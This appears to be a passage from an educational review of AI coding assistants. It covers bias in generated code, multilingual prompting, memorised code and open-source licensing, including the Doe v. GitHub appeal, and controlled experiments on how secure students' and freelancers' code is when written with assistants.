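### Asking for fair code

Asking for unbiased code has had mixed results. When Huang and colleagues listed the protected attributes and told GPT-4 to avoid bias, its overall bias score fell from 59.9% to 36.2%. The same request raised PaLM 2's score from 18.0% to 31.1%. Adding examples of fair code raised GPT-4's score to 68.6%. The researchers suspect that longer requests worsened the results because they mentioned the protected attributes more often.

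In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble when they told the four models from *Bias Unveiled* to think step by step and consider fairness. GPT-3.5's bias score rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, Google's model also got worse, and the other two hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped, but their prompts did not mention fairness, and they used different tasks and mostly different models. It is hard to tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

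Specific feedback worked much better. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4's functions, reported the failures to the model and asked for corrections. When the request also told the model to work out which attributes might cause bias, the overall score fell to 4.8% with the test results, compared with 32.3% without them. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this kind of feedback three times, and its score fell from 60.6% to 29.2%, then 15.4%, then 8.8%.

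The feedback probably helped so much because the model was bad at finding the problem on its own. When GPT-3.5 was shown its own age-biased functions, it recognised the bias in only 19% of them. Newer models may do better. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that two models' explanations of bias were about 80% similar to those written by people, though this figure measures similarity and can't be compared directly with the 19%.

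Repairing biased code can also change what the program does. Huang and colleagues compared ten functions before and after correction and found that three no longer worked similarly. Rabbi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a separate checking agent that decides in advance which attributes a task needs and then reviews the code. This setup cut bias by 65% compared with a single agent, and the programs made better use of the relevant attributes.

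Students can do a simple version of this check themselves. Unlike a search for vulnerabilities, it takes no specialist knowledge. One line is enough to compare two loan applicants:

```python
assert can_get_loan(50000, 15000, "male") == can_get_loan(50000, 15000, "female")
```

The program stops with an error if the answers differ. An even simpler fix is to remove gender from the function's inputs when the decision doesn't need it. Neither step rules out every kind of unfairness, because other information can stand in for the missing trait. A loan rule based on postcode, for example, may disadvantage an ethnic group that lives mostly in certain areas.

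None of these social-bias studies measured how often students receive biased functions in real assignments, whether they notice the bias, or whether they hand the code in. A teacher could find out fairly easily by setting a scholarship-ranking task, letting students use their usual assistants, and running the paired test on the submissions.

### Requests in other languages

Students may also get worse help because of the language they write in. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) compares the accuracy of generated code for the same kinds of problems in different human languages. The gap between the best and worst language was 3.6 to 6.6 percentage points for open models, depending on the set of problems, and 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed ones. Accuracy was often highest in the languages that a problem set officially supported, so part of the gap may come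 from translation quality, which would matter less to a student writing in their own language.

The gap can be much wider for explanations. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) covers code comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers. One model wrote correct comments 81% of the time in English but only 11% of the time in Chinese. The Chinese figure is an extreme case, and it measures the accuracy of the comments, not the code. But beginners rely on explanations, so a student could receive a working program with a misleading account of how it works.

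The researchers blame a shortage of non-English training material. Open-source projects discourage contributions in languages other than English, and some advice on training models is to leave out non-English code. A student can get around this by writing in English, but then has to describe a programming problem in a second language. Comparisons between languages do not measure how much imperfect English affects the answer.

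*Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2024) examines multilingual prompting as a way to help students who are not native English speakers. Measuring whether an assistant helps native and non-native speakers equally in a course would require comparing students with similar programming knowledge, since stronger students may get more from an assistant in any language. Unequal help is a separate issue from AI detectors that wrongly accuse non-native writers.

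### Preferred languages, libraries and styles

AI coding assistants also tend to choose some tools over others. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examines their choices in practical programming tasks and in the initial code for new projects. The models strongly favoured Python. This matters little when homework specifies a language, but in an open-ended project, a student who accepts the first suggestion may be committed to that language for the rest of the term. A student building a phone app, for example, might be better off with another language but not know to ask about alternatives.

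The preference for well-known tools has advantages, since they usually have plenty of documentation and make it easier to get a first version working and connect it to other software. But a package can stay familiar to a model after it has stopped being safe, as csurf did.

There is less evidence on whether generated code is too advanced for beginners, as Becker and colleagues worry. The tools' general preference for Python does not show whether the Python they write suits a beginner. A teacher could measure this by listing the constructions students have been taught by a given week and counting how many generated answers use anything not on the list.

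## Copied code and open-source licences

Assistants mostly produce new combinations of familiar code, but sometimes they reproduce, exactly or almost exactly, a passage that a particular person wrote. This is called memorisation. The author normally owns the copyright in the original, so what a student may do with the copy depends on the original's licence.

### What the licences require

Open-source licences very commonly require attribution. Judge Eric Miller explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) that this means any copy of the code, or anything derived from it, must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice.

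The MIT licence lets people change the code, sell it or build it into a closed-source commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a program that incorporates GPL code must license the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available to whoever receives it, a condition known as copyleft. The GPL does allow people to charge for the program, though students often think it doesn't.

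Most of these duties begin when somebody passes the code on:

| What the students do | Code under MIT | Code under the GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Run it on their own laptops | No duties | No duties |
| Publish the project | Keep the notice | Keep the notice and use the GPL for the whole program |
| Sell an app | Keep the notice | The same, and give customers the source code |
| Run it on their own web server | No duties | No duties, though a variant called the AGPL requires them to offer users the source |

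Public code with no licence gives students fewer rights than either of these. The author has let people read it, but hasn't given general permission to reuse it.

### A near-copy in a student project

Suppose three students are building a timetable app, and one of them asks an assistant for a function that finds overlapping events. An open-source calendar (invented here) already has one:

```python
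# Copyright (C) 2019 Ana Ruiz. Licensed under the GNU GPL, version 3.
def find_clashes(events):
    events = sorted(events, key=lambda e: e.start)
    clashes = []
    for first, second in zip(events, events[1:]):
        if second.start < first.end:
            clashes.append((first, second))
    return clashes
```

The assistant writes this:

```python
def get_conflicts(items):
    items = sorted(items, key=lambda i: i.start)
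    conflicts = []
    for a, b in zip(items, items[1:]):
        if b.start < a.end:
            conflicts.append((a, b))
    return conflicts
```

The copyright line is gone and no line of the function matches exactly, but the only changes to the function are to the names. Both versions also mistakenly compare each event only with the next one, so a meeting that lasts all morning and overlaps with two short ones produces a single warning. Shared mistakes can be evidence of copying, although two beginners could easily make this one independently.

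Copyright may not protect a seven-line function that compares start and end times, because copyright covers the way an author expressed something, and there are few sensible ways to write such a function. The legal risk is more realistic if the generated code matches existing code for 80 lines and has the same unusual structure.

Suppose the app does contain Ruiz's GPL code without its licence notice. While the app is just coursework, the licence hardly matters. But if the students publish the app under the MIT licence, they offer everyone permission to use Ruiz's code in closed products, which they have no right to do without Ruiz's agreement. If they later sell the app without its source code, they breach the GPL more directly. In the United States, not knowing about the missing notice is no defence to copyright infringement, though it can reduce the damages.

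The problem is usually easy to fix if somebody notices it. The students can write a replacement from a plain description of the task, or release the app under the GPL with Ruiz's copyright notice. Version 3 of the GPL also restores the rights of first-time violators who fix the problem within 30 days after the author notifies them.

### How often models reproduce existing code

Whether researchers find copying depends on what they count as a copy. An exact text search would miss the timetable function. Researchers can replace all the names with placeholders before comparing, or compare the structure of the two programs. They can also check whether the programs behave alike, which is harder and which *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) addresses. Looser definitions catch more disguised copies, but also more programs that two people would naturally write the same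 way.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *LiCoEval*, a benchmark of licence compliance. They first looked for a level of similarity between generated and existing code high enough to rule out independent writing, then tested 14 models against it. Even the top-performing models produced code "strikingly similar" to existing open-source code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most of the models failed to give accurate licence information for these copies, particularly for code under copyleft licences.

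If each function had an independent 1% chance of being a near-copy, a team that accepted 100 functions for a project would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one near-copy (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough illustration, since the benchmark's tasks are not a sample of student projects.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test with more than 70,000 generated functions. ChatGPT was more likely to reproduce copyleft code when it was given more surrounding code, and less likely when the researchers increased the randomness of its output. A student who extends an existing open-source project therefore probably runs a higher risk of copying such code than one who starts from an empty file.

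These figures come from models that students have mostly stopped using. It is hard to say how the rate has changed, partly because researchers can examine open models much more easily than commercial ones. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), for example, covers open models such as Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are far smaller than the leading assistants.

The strongest models still memorise code, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol showed in the security tests described earlier. But agents in those tests had to rebuild parts of well-known projects, which makes recall much more likely than in an ordinary assignment.

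### Filters and their limits

In 2022 GitHub gave Copilot users a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. The software compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. GitHub later added an option to show these suggestions with links to the matching files and their licences. This option is often more useful to students because it lets them credit the source.

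A filter can only find code that is in its index, so it will miss code that exists only on another site and may miss very recent code. It may also miss a passage too short to trigger a comparison. Software that compares text can also miss a copy that has been rewritten more heavily than the one in the timetable example.

Even an exact match may come with the wrong licence. People often copy code between projects, and some drop the licence notice or replace it with their own. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes identical or nearly identical passages under different licences as an open research problem. If somebody had pasted Ruiz's function into an MIT project, a filter might find that copy first, and the students might wrongly believe that the MIT licence applied.

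Asking the assistant where its code came from is less reliable than using a filter, because a model doesn't keep a record of which training files influenced an answer. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, a 2025 study of Gemini and Bing Copilot, found that the assistants supplied both relevant and irrelevant links. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches online for similar code and reports the likely origin and licence.

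Developers can also filter code by licence before training. For its training collection, The Stack, the BigCode project selected 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code from more than 102 terabytes of raw material. This removes most of the copyleft problem, although according to the survey, automatic licence detection makes errors in both directions. Filtering doesn't remove the duty to give credit, since permissive licences such as MIT still require the copyright notice. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) examines another approach, differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model.

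### Doe v. GitHub

The class action that educators were citing in 2023 is *Doe v. GitHub*. In 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that Copilot and the original Codex model could reproduce their code without the licence information. Their complaint included examples of what they called "essentially verbatim" copies.

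The programmers relied heavily on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. It prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms, when they know or should know that this will help infringement. The claim could have been very expensive because the law allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

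Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. In June 2024 he also dismissed the section 1202(b) claim for good. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that Tigar required the work without the notice to be identical to the original. Under that rule, the renamed variables in the timetable function could defeat Ruiz's claim.

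*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes a growing split among other trial courts over this requirement. Tigar let the programmers appeal the point before the rest of the case was finished. The *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) argues from the law's wording, context and purpose that section 1202(b) doesn't require an identical copy.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. It accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But Miller reasoned that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot generates a new work that never contained the notice, so it does not "remove or alter" information from an existing copy.

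In the timetable example, a student who downloads Ruiz's file and deletes the first line has removed her notice. Under this reasoning, an assistant that generates the function without that line has not removed the notice, even though the two files could end up identical. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that similarity can still help show that someone removed the notice from a real copy.

The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices while preparing the code for training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had raised it too late. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court sufficient notice of it.

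| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copilot's output removes notices | The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal |
| The companies removed notices before training | The Ninth Circuit declined to consider it |
| Two claims for breach of contract | Still before the trial court |
| Fraud, interference with contracts and several others | Tigar dismissed them in 2023 |

The remaining contract claims are closer to what most people mean by breaking an open-source licence. The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling is in mid-December 2026.

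Supporters of both sides have described the case in sweeping terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, put "saves AI Training" in its headline. That overstates the ruling, because the court did not decide whether training on public code is lawful. CCIA acknowledges that generated code can still lead to liability. The ruling gives the students with Ruiz's function no general permission to use it, because she could sue them for ordinary copyright infringement without relying on section 1202.

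### Memorised text in other cases

The closest rulings on memorised text concern song lyrics. GEMA, a German music rights organisation, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were legally copies and that OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible when ChatGPT repeated them. If other courts apply this reasoning to programs, a model that has memorised a GPL function could infringe copyright before any student asks for the function. However, this is a lower-court decision from one country, and lyrics have much clearer copyright protection than most short functions.

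Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over 499 sets of lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cited the GitHub decision against the publishers' DMCA claim. Anthropic also argues that users, not the company, are responsible for any lyrics that Claude produces. The judge had not decided these questions by mid-October. If courts accept the argument about users for code too, more of the responsibility for a copied function could fall on the student who asked for it.

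### Is training on public code fair to its authors?

Supporters of training argue that programmers published their code for others to read and reuse. Human programmers also learn from public code without crediting every project they have read. A model draws on so many files that most of its output has no single author to credit. In US law, this debate is largely about fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that AI training serves a highly "transformative" purpose, which favours fair use, but he acknowledged sharp disagreement.

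Open-source authors object that they shared their code on certain conditions. Many work without pay, and credit helps them find jobs and contributors. Authors who choose the GPL also want improvements to stay open. They see companies using their work to build commercial assistants, whose output may go into closed products without credit.

US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be. One of them, Vince Chhabria (2025), also reasoned that a company can't intend to help infringement if the use it has in mind is fair. The programmers' argument about training might therefore have failed even if they had raised it in time. But on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ross Intelligence's AI training was not fair use, as PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence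 tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build its own research tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and Ross has asked for a rehearing.

People also disagree about the remedy. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the GitHub ruling as a win for programmers and internet users. CCIA warned that a broader rule could also expose individuals who adapt other people's work to liability. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported the programmers who sued.

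Programmers seem to have the strongest case for credit when a tool nearly copies their code. If 80 lines closely match one project, a filter can often identify the source, and the company can show the licence notice with little effort. Nobody can sensibly credit the millions of people whose code was used to train a model to write a loop.

### Who owns the generated code

Students may not own the copyright in what an assistant writes for them. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright requires a human author and that prompts alone generally don't give the user enough control over the result. People can still have copyright in the parts they write, their creative changes to the output, and an original selection or arrangement of the material. The Office decides case by case whether a person's contribution is enough.

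If a student asks an agent for a complete app and publishes it unchanged, they may have no copyright to enforce when somebody copies it. An assistant's terms of service may say that the user owns the output, but a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. Even if the new code is unprotected, Ruiz keeps his rights in any old code it contains.

Teams that want to sell their work should keep a record of what they wrote themselves. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting their engineers' contributions for this reason and relying more on trade secrets. Code in a public GitHub repository cannot be protected as a trade secret.

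University policies on who owns student work vary, but many American universities let students keep the rights to ordinary coursework, with exceptions for paid research, sponsored projects or heavy use of university resources. A team planning a company should check the policy before the project starts, especially if an outside firm set the assignment.

### Legal duties and academic credit

A student can follow a code licence and still misrepresent who wrote the code. Public-domain code, for instance, has no copyright conditions, but submitting it as one's own is still misattribution. Conversely, a team may satisfy its teacher by crediting the original programmer in its report, then breach the GPL by selling the app without its source code.

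*Academic Integrity at MIT*, the university's handbook for students, compares code to academic writing. Students who use or adapt somebody else's code must cite it, normally in a comment beside the code. In a course that allows assistants, the comment can record both sources:

```python
# Adapted from find_clashes by Ana Ruiz (GPL version 3).
# An AI assistant suggested this version. We fixed the missed overlaps.
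```

The comment shows the teacher where the function came from and what the students did. To publish the app, they would still need to release it under the GPL and include Ruiz's copyright notice and the full licence.

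## Experiments on the security of code written with an assistant

Researchers who study whether assistants make people's code less secure usually assign the tool at random. If participants chose for themselves, those who used the assistant might be weaker or more careless programmers, and it would be hard to separate that difference from the assistant's effect.

Two teams published experiments of this kind in 2022 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Both used early versions of Codex, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. People still cite them, but often mention only one.

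### Less secure code and more confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 47 participants, 85% of them students. The researchers had recruited 54 people but excluded seven who failed a screening question or quit. Of the 47, 33 had an assistant based on Codex and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague.

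| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

One of the clearest differences between the groups was on the encryption task, where about half of the participants with the assistant wrote an insecure answer, compared with 14% of those without it. Some used a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another and is very easy to break.

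In the folder task, participants had to write a function that opens files only in `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to make the function reject anything outside the folder. The assistant added a check that the file's path starts with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes this check and still points outside the folder, because `..` means the parent folder.

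In the signing task, another participant received code that was missing an import. They used the error message to fix it, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. This is a sensible way to check whether a program works, but the code was still insecure.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant, unsure about a detail of a key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

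Within the assistant group, participants who trusted the tool more tended to write less secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This doesn't show that trust caused the flaws, because people who know more about security may both write safer code and be more suspicious of the tool. On the database task, participants with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for the rest.

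Perry and colleagues conclude that the assistant's users wrote "significantly less secure code", but the statistics are weaker than this suggests. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and researchers normally want it below 0.05. Simple comparisons on some individual tasks met this standard. But when Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for people's experience, the p-value was 0.056. With the same adjustment, none of the five tasks met the stricter threshold they set to account for running several tests.

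The database result also has a discrepancy. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, and call the difference statistically significant. But their table lists 21% for the group without the assistant, which would be three people instead of one and would leave the difference well short of significance.

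### At most 10% more severe bugs

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. The program stores its items as a linked list, a chain in which each item records where the next one is in memory. C leaves most of the memory handling to programmers, who can easily write past the end of a piece of text or keep using memory that the program has already released. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions. Half of them had a version of Codex that suggested code as they typed, much like Copilot.

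Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together, without knowing which group had written each one. They found no sign that the assistant made the code much less secure, and they supported this finding with an unusual test.

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the two groups are equal and looks for evidence of a difference. If it finds none, the groups may really be alike, or the experiment may just have been too small. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by starting from the opposite assumption, that the assisted group is worse by more than some tolerable margin. The researchers set the margin at 10%, so they needed evidence for this:

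assisted bug rate < 1.10 × unassisted bug rate

With a 10% margin, if the unassisted students made 20 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, the limit for the assisted students would be 22. The assistant passes the test if the assisted students' results would be very unlikely with a true rate of 22 or more. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a new treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse than the old one's. The 10% margin is a judgement borrowed from medicine, and Sandoval and colleagues say that other organisations may want a different one.

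For functions that compiled, the results supported the claim that students with the assistant wrote at most 10% more severe bugs per line than students without it (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), even though the assisted students averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line. The 10% in the headline result is therefore an upper limit, not a measured increase in bugs.

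The result also depends on how one counts bugs. Assisted students wrote more code, so they look better when bugs are counted per line than per function. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, about 6% more than the other students' 2.09. They also completed more functions (204 against 139), so they produced 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290. The rate per line is a fair measure of how carefully a group wrote its code, but the total may matter more to somebody who has to run the finished program.

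In the assisted group, people had typed 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, some of which they had edited. Since they had also typed 60% of the code, typed and suggested code were about equally buggy. However, the assistant sometimes repeated the same mistake. One student received 20 suggestions with the same memory error and accepted ten of them, and five instances of the error remained in the final file.

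The researchers assigned 105 students to two groups, and nearly half then dropped out. The groups ended up the same size, which is mildly reassuring. But if weaker students gave up more often when they had no assistant, the comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Three of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing a specific safe method, such as a sound encryption library or a placeholder in a database command, so a suggestion that used the wrong method could ruin the whole answer. The shopping list task had many small opportunities for error, and students made many mistakes with or without help. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their one task in C.

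Model quality is a less likely explanation, because the people who wrote less secure code had the more powerful version of Codex. They also had two hours instead of two weeks, and had to copy answers from a separate panel. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully they checked the code.

The researchers also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues counted people who gave a secure answer to a short task, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line in a longer program. Neither result rules out the other, especially as the first is statistically borderline. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the shopping list experiment and warns that "no worse than control" does not mean safe. He thinks the result could differ for a web application, where the common flaws are injection and faulty logins.

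*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) used a third design, in which 25 people, 23 of them students, solved one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. All were told to write secure code. One problem was a sign-in function and the other processed a file of transactions. CodeQL, the analyser from the first Copilot tests, missed every flaw in the trial samples, so two people checked the solutions by hand and scored each one from 0 to 100 for the share of possible flaws it avoided.

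For the sign-in problem, the median score was about 82 with or without Copilot. For the harder transaction problem, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help more with difficult work, but there were only 18 valid solutions to that problem, and a gap of this size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote safer code with Copilot and nine without it.

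### How to store a password

In the more recent *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked students and freelance developers to finish a website's registration page, which has to store each new user's password. The researchers varied the instructions participants received.

A website should store only a hash, or scrambled version, of each password, because a thief who copied plain-text passwords could log in as any user. The hash function is practically impossible to reverse. When somebody logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. For example, the hash function SHA-256 always turns `password` into the same 64 characters, starting with `5e884898`.

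Hashing the same password always gives the same result, so an attacker can hash millions of common passwords in advance and look for matches in a stolen database. A salt, which is a random string that the site creates for each user, prevents this. The site combines the salt with the password before hashing and stores it beside the hash. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and the attacker has to start guessing again for each of them.

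SHA-256 is also so fast that a good graphics card can try billions of password guesses a second. BCrypt, a function made for passwords, adds a salt automatically and repeats its calculation many times to slow the attacker down. Argon2 can also use a lot of memory, which makes it harder to try many guesses at once.

Yardim and colleagues scored each submission from 0 to 7. Here is how four of the students' submissions earned their points:

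| Requirement | Unsalted SHA-256 | Salted SHA-256 | BCrypt | Argon2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site hashes the password | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The hash has at least 160 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The password has a salt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The salt is random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The salt has at least 32 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The calculation is slow enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The function needs a lot of memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
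| Total | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The researchers treat 6 as the industry standard. The score is a convenient summary, but its points are not equally important. Another student used the PBKDF2 function with 65,536 repetitions and also scored 5, because the hash was slightly too short. Guessing passwords from that student's database would take far longer than from the one with salted SHA-256, which runs its calculation only once.

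### Twenty-one students in a laboratory

The students took part at a German university between August and November 2023. They had up to eight hours to complete a half-finished Java program for a university social network. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got no extra instructions, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one had to store the password securely, and one had to do both.

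| Instructions | Students | Storage worked | Hashed the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use AI | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Store the password securely | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Four of the five students given both instructions hashed the password, and none of the five without instructions did. This is weaker evidence for combining the two instructions than it appears, because the uninstructed students never managed to store any user data, and we can't tell whether they would have hashed the passwords in a working program. Most of the failures involved the database and the server, so the table partly measures how well the students coped with an awkward set-up.

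Chance may also have made the groups unequal. On a 4-to-28 scale of experience with the required tools, students given only the security instruction averaged 8.8, while those given both instructions averaged 13.8. Only one of the six students in the less experienced group got the storage working.

The screen recordings are more informative than the totals. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt to two students who had both instructions, and both dropped it because it required an external library. One had trouble importing the library and told ChatGPT, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT offered unsalted SHA-256, and the student scored 2. The other, who had already mentioned a random salt, asked for a version in pure Java and got salted SHA-256, which scored 5.

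Both students could have done better without an external library. A third student in the same group used PBKDF2, which comes with Java, and scored 5.5 after losing half a point by changing ChatGPT's code. ChatGPT could have suggested PBKDF2 to the other two, but they would have needed to know that the replacement was weaker before they could ask for something better.

A student with no security instruction got the only perfect score. This student already knew about hashing, and read a guide to password storage from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and found a discussion of Argon2 on the programming forum Stack Overflow before asking Microsoft Copilot for the code. Another student scored 6 by copying BCrypt code from ChatGPT and still didn't know what a salt was.

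Some students ignored good security advice. In one answer, ChatGPT mentioned BCrypt, a password-hashing function, among several suggestions for making the program work. The student followed all the others but left out the hashing, then said in the interview that they would have stored the password securely if a company had set the task. Students often treat an assignment as a list of requirements, and this assignment didn't include security as one.

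### Eighty freelance developers

Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. The freelancers averaged nearly seven years of Java experience, and all but two completed a working registration page, which makes the results much easier to interpret. The researchers again used four groups, this time of 20 people each. If a freelancer submitted a program that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for a revised version that stored them securely.

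| Instructions | First submission in plain text | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction made a large difference. Of the 40 freelancers who did not receive it, 32 first submitted passwords in plain text, compared with only nine of those who did. Both groups with the instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. The evidence was strongest when comparing the group given only the security instruction with the group given only the AI instruction (p = 0.00009), and weakest when comparing the group given both instructions with the group given neither (p = 0.048). The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

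The later request worked too. Of the 41 people who received it, 35 revised their programs, and the average score of the uninstructed group rose from 1.3 to 5.2. Many of the developers could protect a password but hadn't until somebody asked. A teacher can do the same by adding one sentence to an assignment, or by returning working code with a request to make it secure.

The instruction to use AI had no clear effect on the first scores. The group with both instructions scored 3.3 on average and the group with only the security instruction scored 4.0, but the difference was not significant. Yardim and colleagues conclude that the AI instruction did not weaken the security instruction. This goes a little too far, because an ordinary significance test on two groups of 20 can't show that they did equally well. That would take something like the non-inferiority test from the shopping list experiment.

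The researchers also compared people who said they used an assistant with people who said they did not. In the group given both instructions, the 13 users averaged 4.6 on their first submission and the seven non-users averaged 0.9. Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI use improves security when people have the right guidance. However, the seven non-users had ignored or missed one of their two instructions, and six of them also submitted passwords in plain text, so they may have read the task less carefully. Because the freelancers chose whether to use AI, the random assignment can show the effect of the instructions but not of using the assistant.

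### Confidence and checking

Of the 40 freelancers who had the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Of the 40 who did not have it, only six submitted any kind of hash at first. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, most of the 31 would probably not have stored the passwords securely without the instruction.

Six freelancers refused to revise submissions that the researchers had flagged, and several of them wrongly believed the passwords were already safe. They had used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters. The result can look scrambled, but anyone can reverse it quickly because Base64 uses no secret key.

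The students expressed more doubt about AI advice, with 14 of the 21 saying they didn't trust an assistant's suggestions about security. Yet only two checked every piece of code before using it. Telling students to be sceptical of assistants may therefore achieve little, since many already are. They need a check they can carry out, such as looking in the database to see whether two users with the same password have the same stored value.

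Professional developers can have similar problems. In an experiment published in July 2026, 44 developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot on tasks involving security interfaces, the ready-made functions that programs use for jobs such as encryption. Copilot helped them write working code and slightly reduced some insecure patterns, but it did not significantly improve how securely they used the interfaces. They rarely mentioned security to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was still insecure.

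Only about 1% of the requests that Perry and colleagues' participants made to Codex mentioned security or safety, even though the researchers had told them that the problems were security-related. Knowing that security matters is apparently not enough to make people ask the assistant for secure code.

This makes the freelancers' response to a single sentence more surprising. One possible reason is that password storage has a well-known correct solution. A developer who reads "store the password securely" can search for that phrase, or paste it into ChatGPT, and will probably find BCrypt. "Write secure code" offers much less guidance when the task is to process a file of transactions, so the instruction may have a smaller effect in other kinds of work.

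### What random assignment shows

The best-supported result in these experiments is that an explicit instruction makes people store passwords more securely. The researchers assigned the instruction at random, the effect was large, and nearly everyone in the freelance study finished the task. However, the participants in that study were freelancers, and the student groups were too small to confirm the size of the effect.

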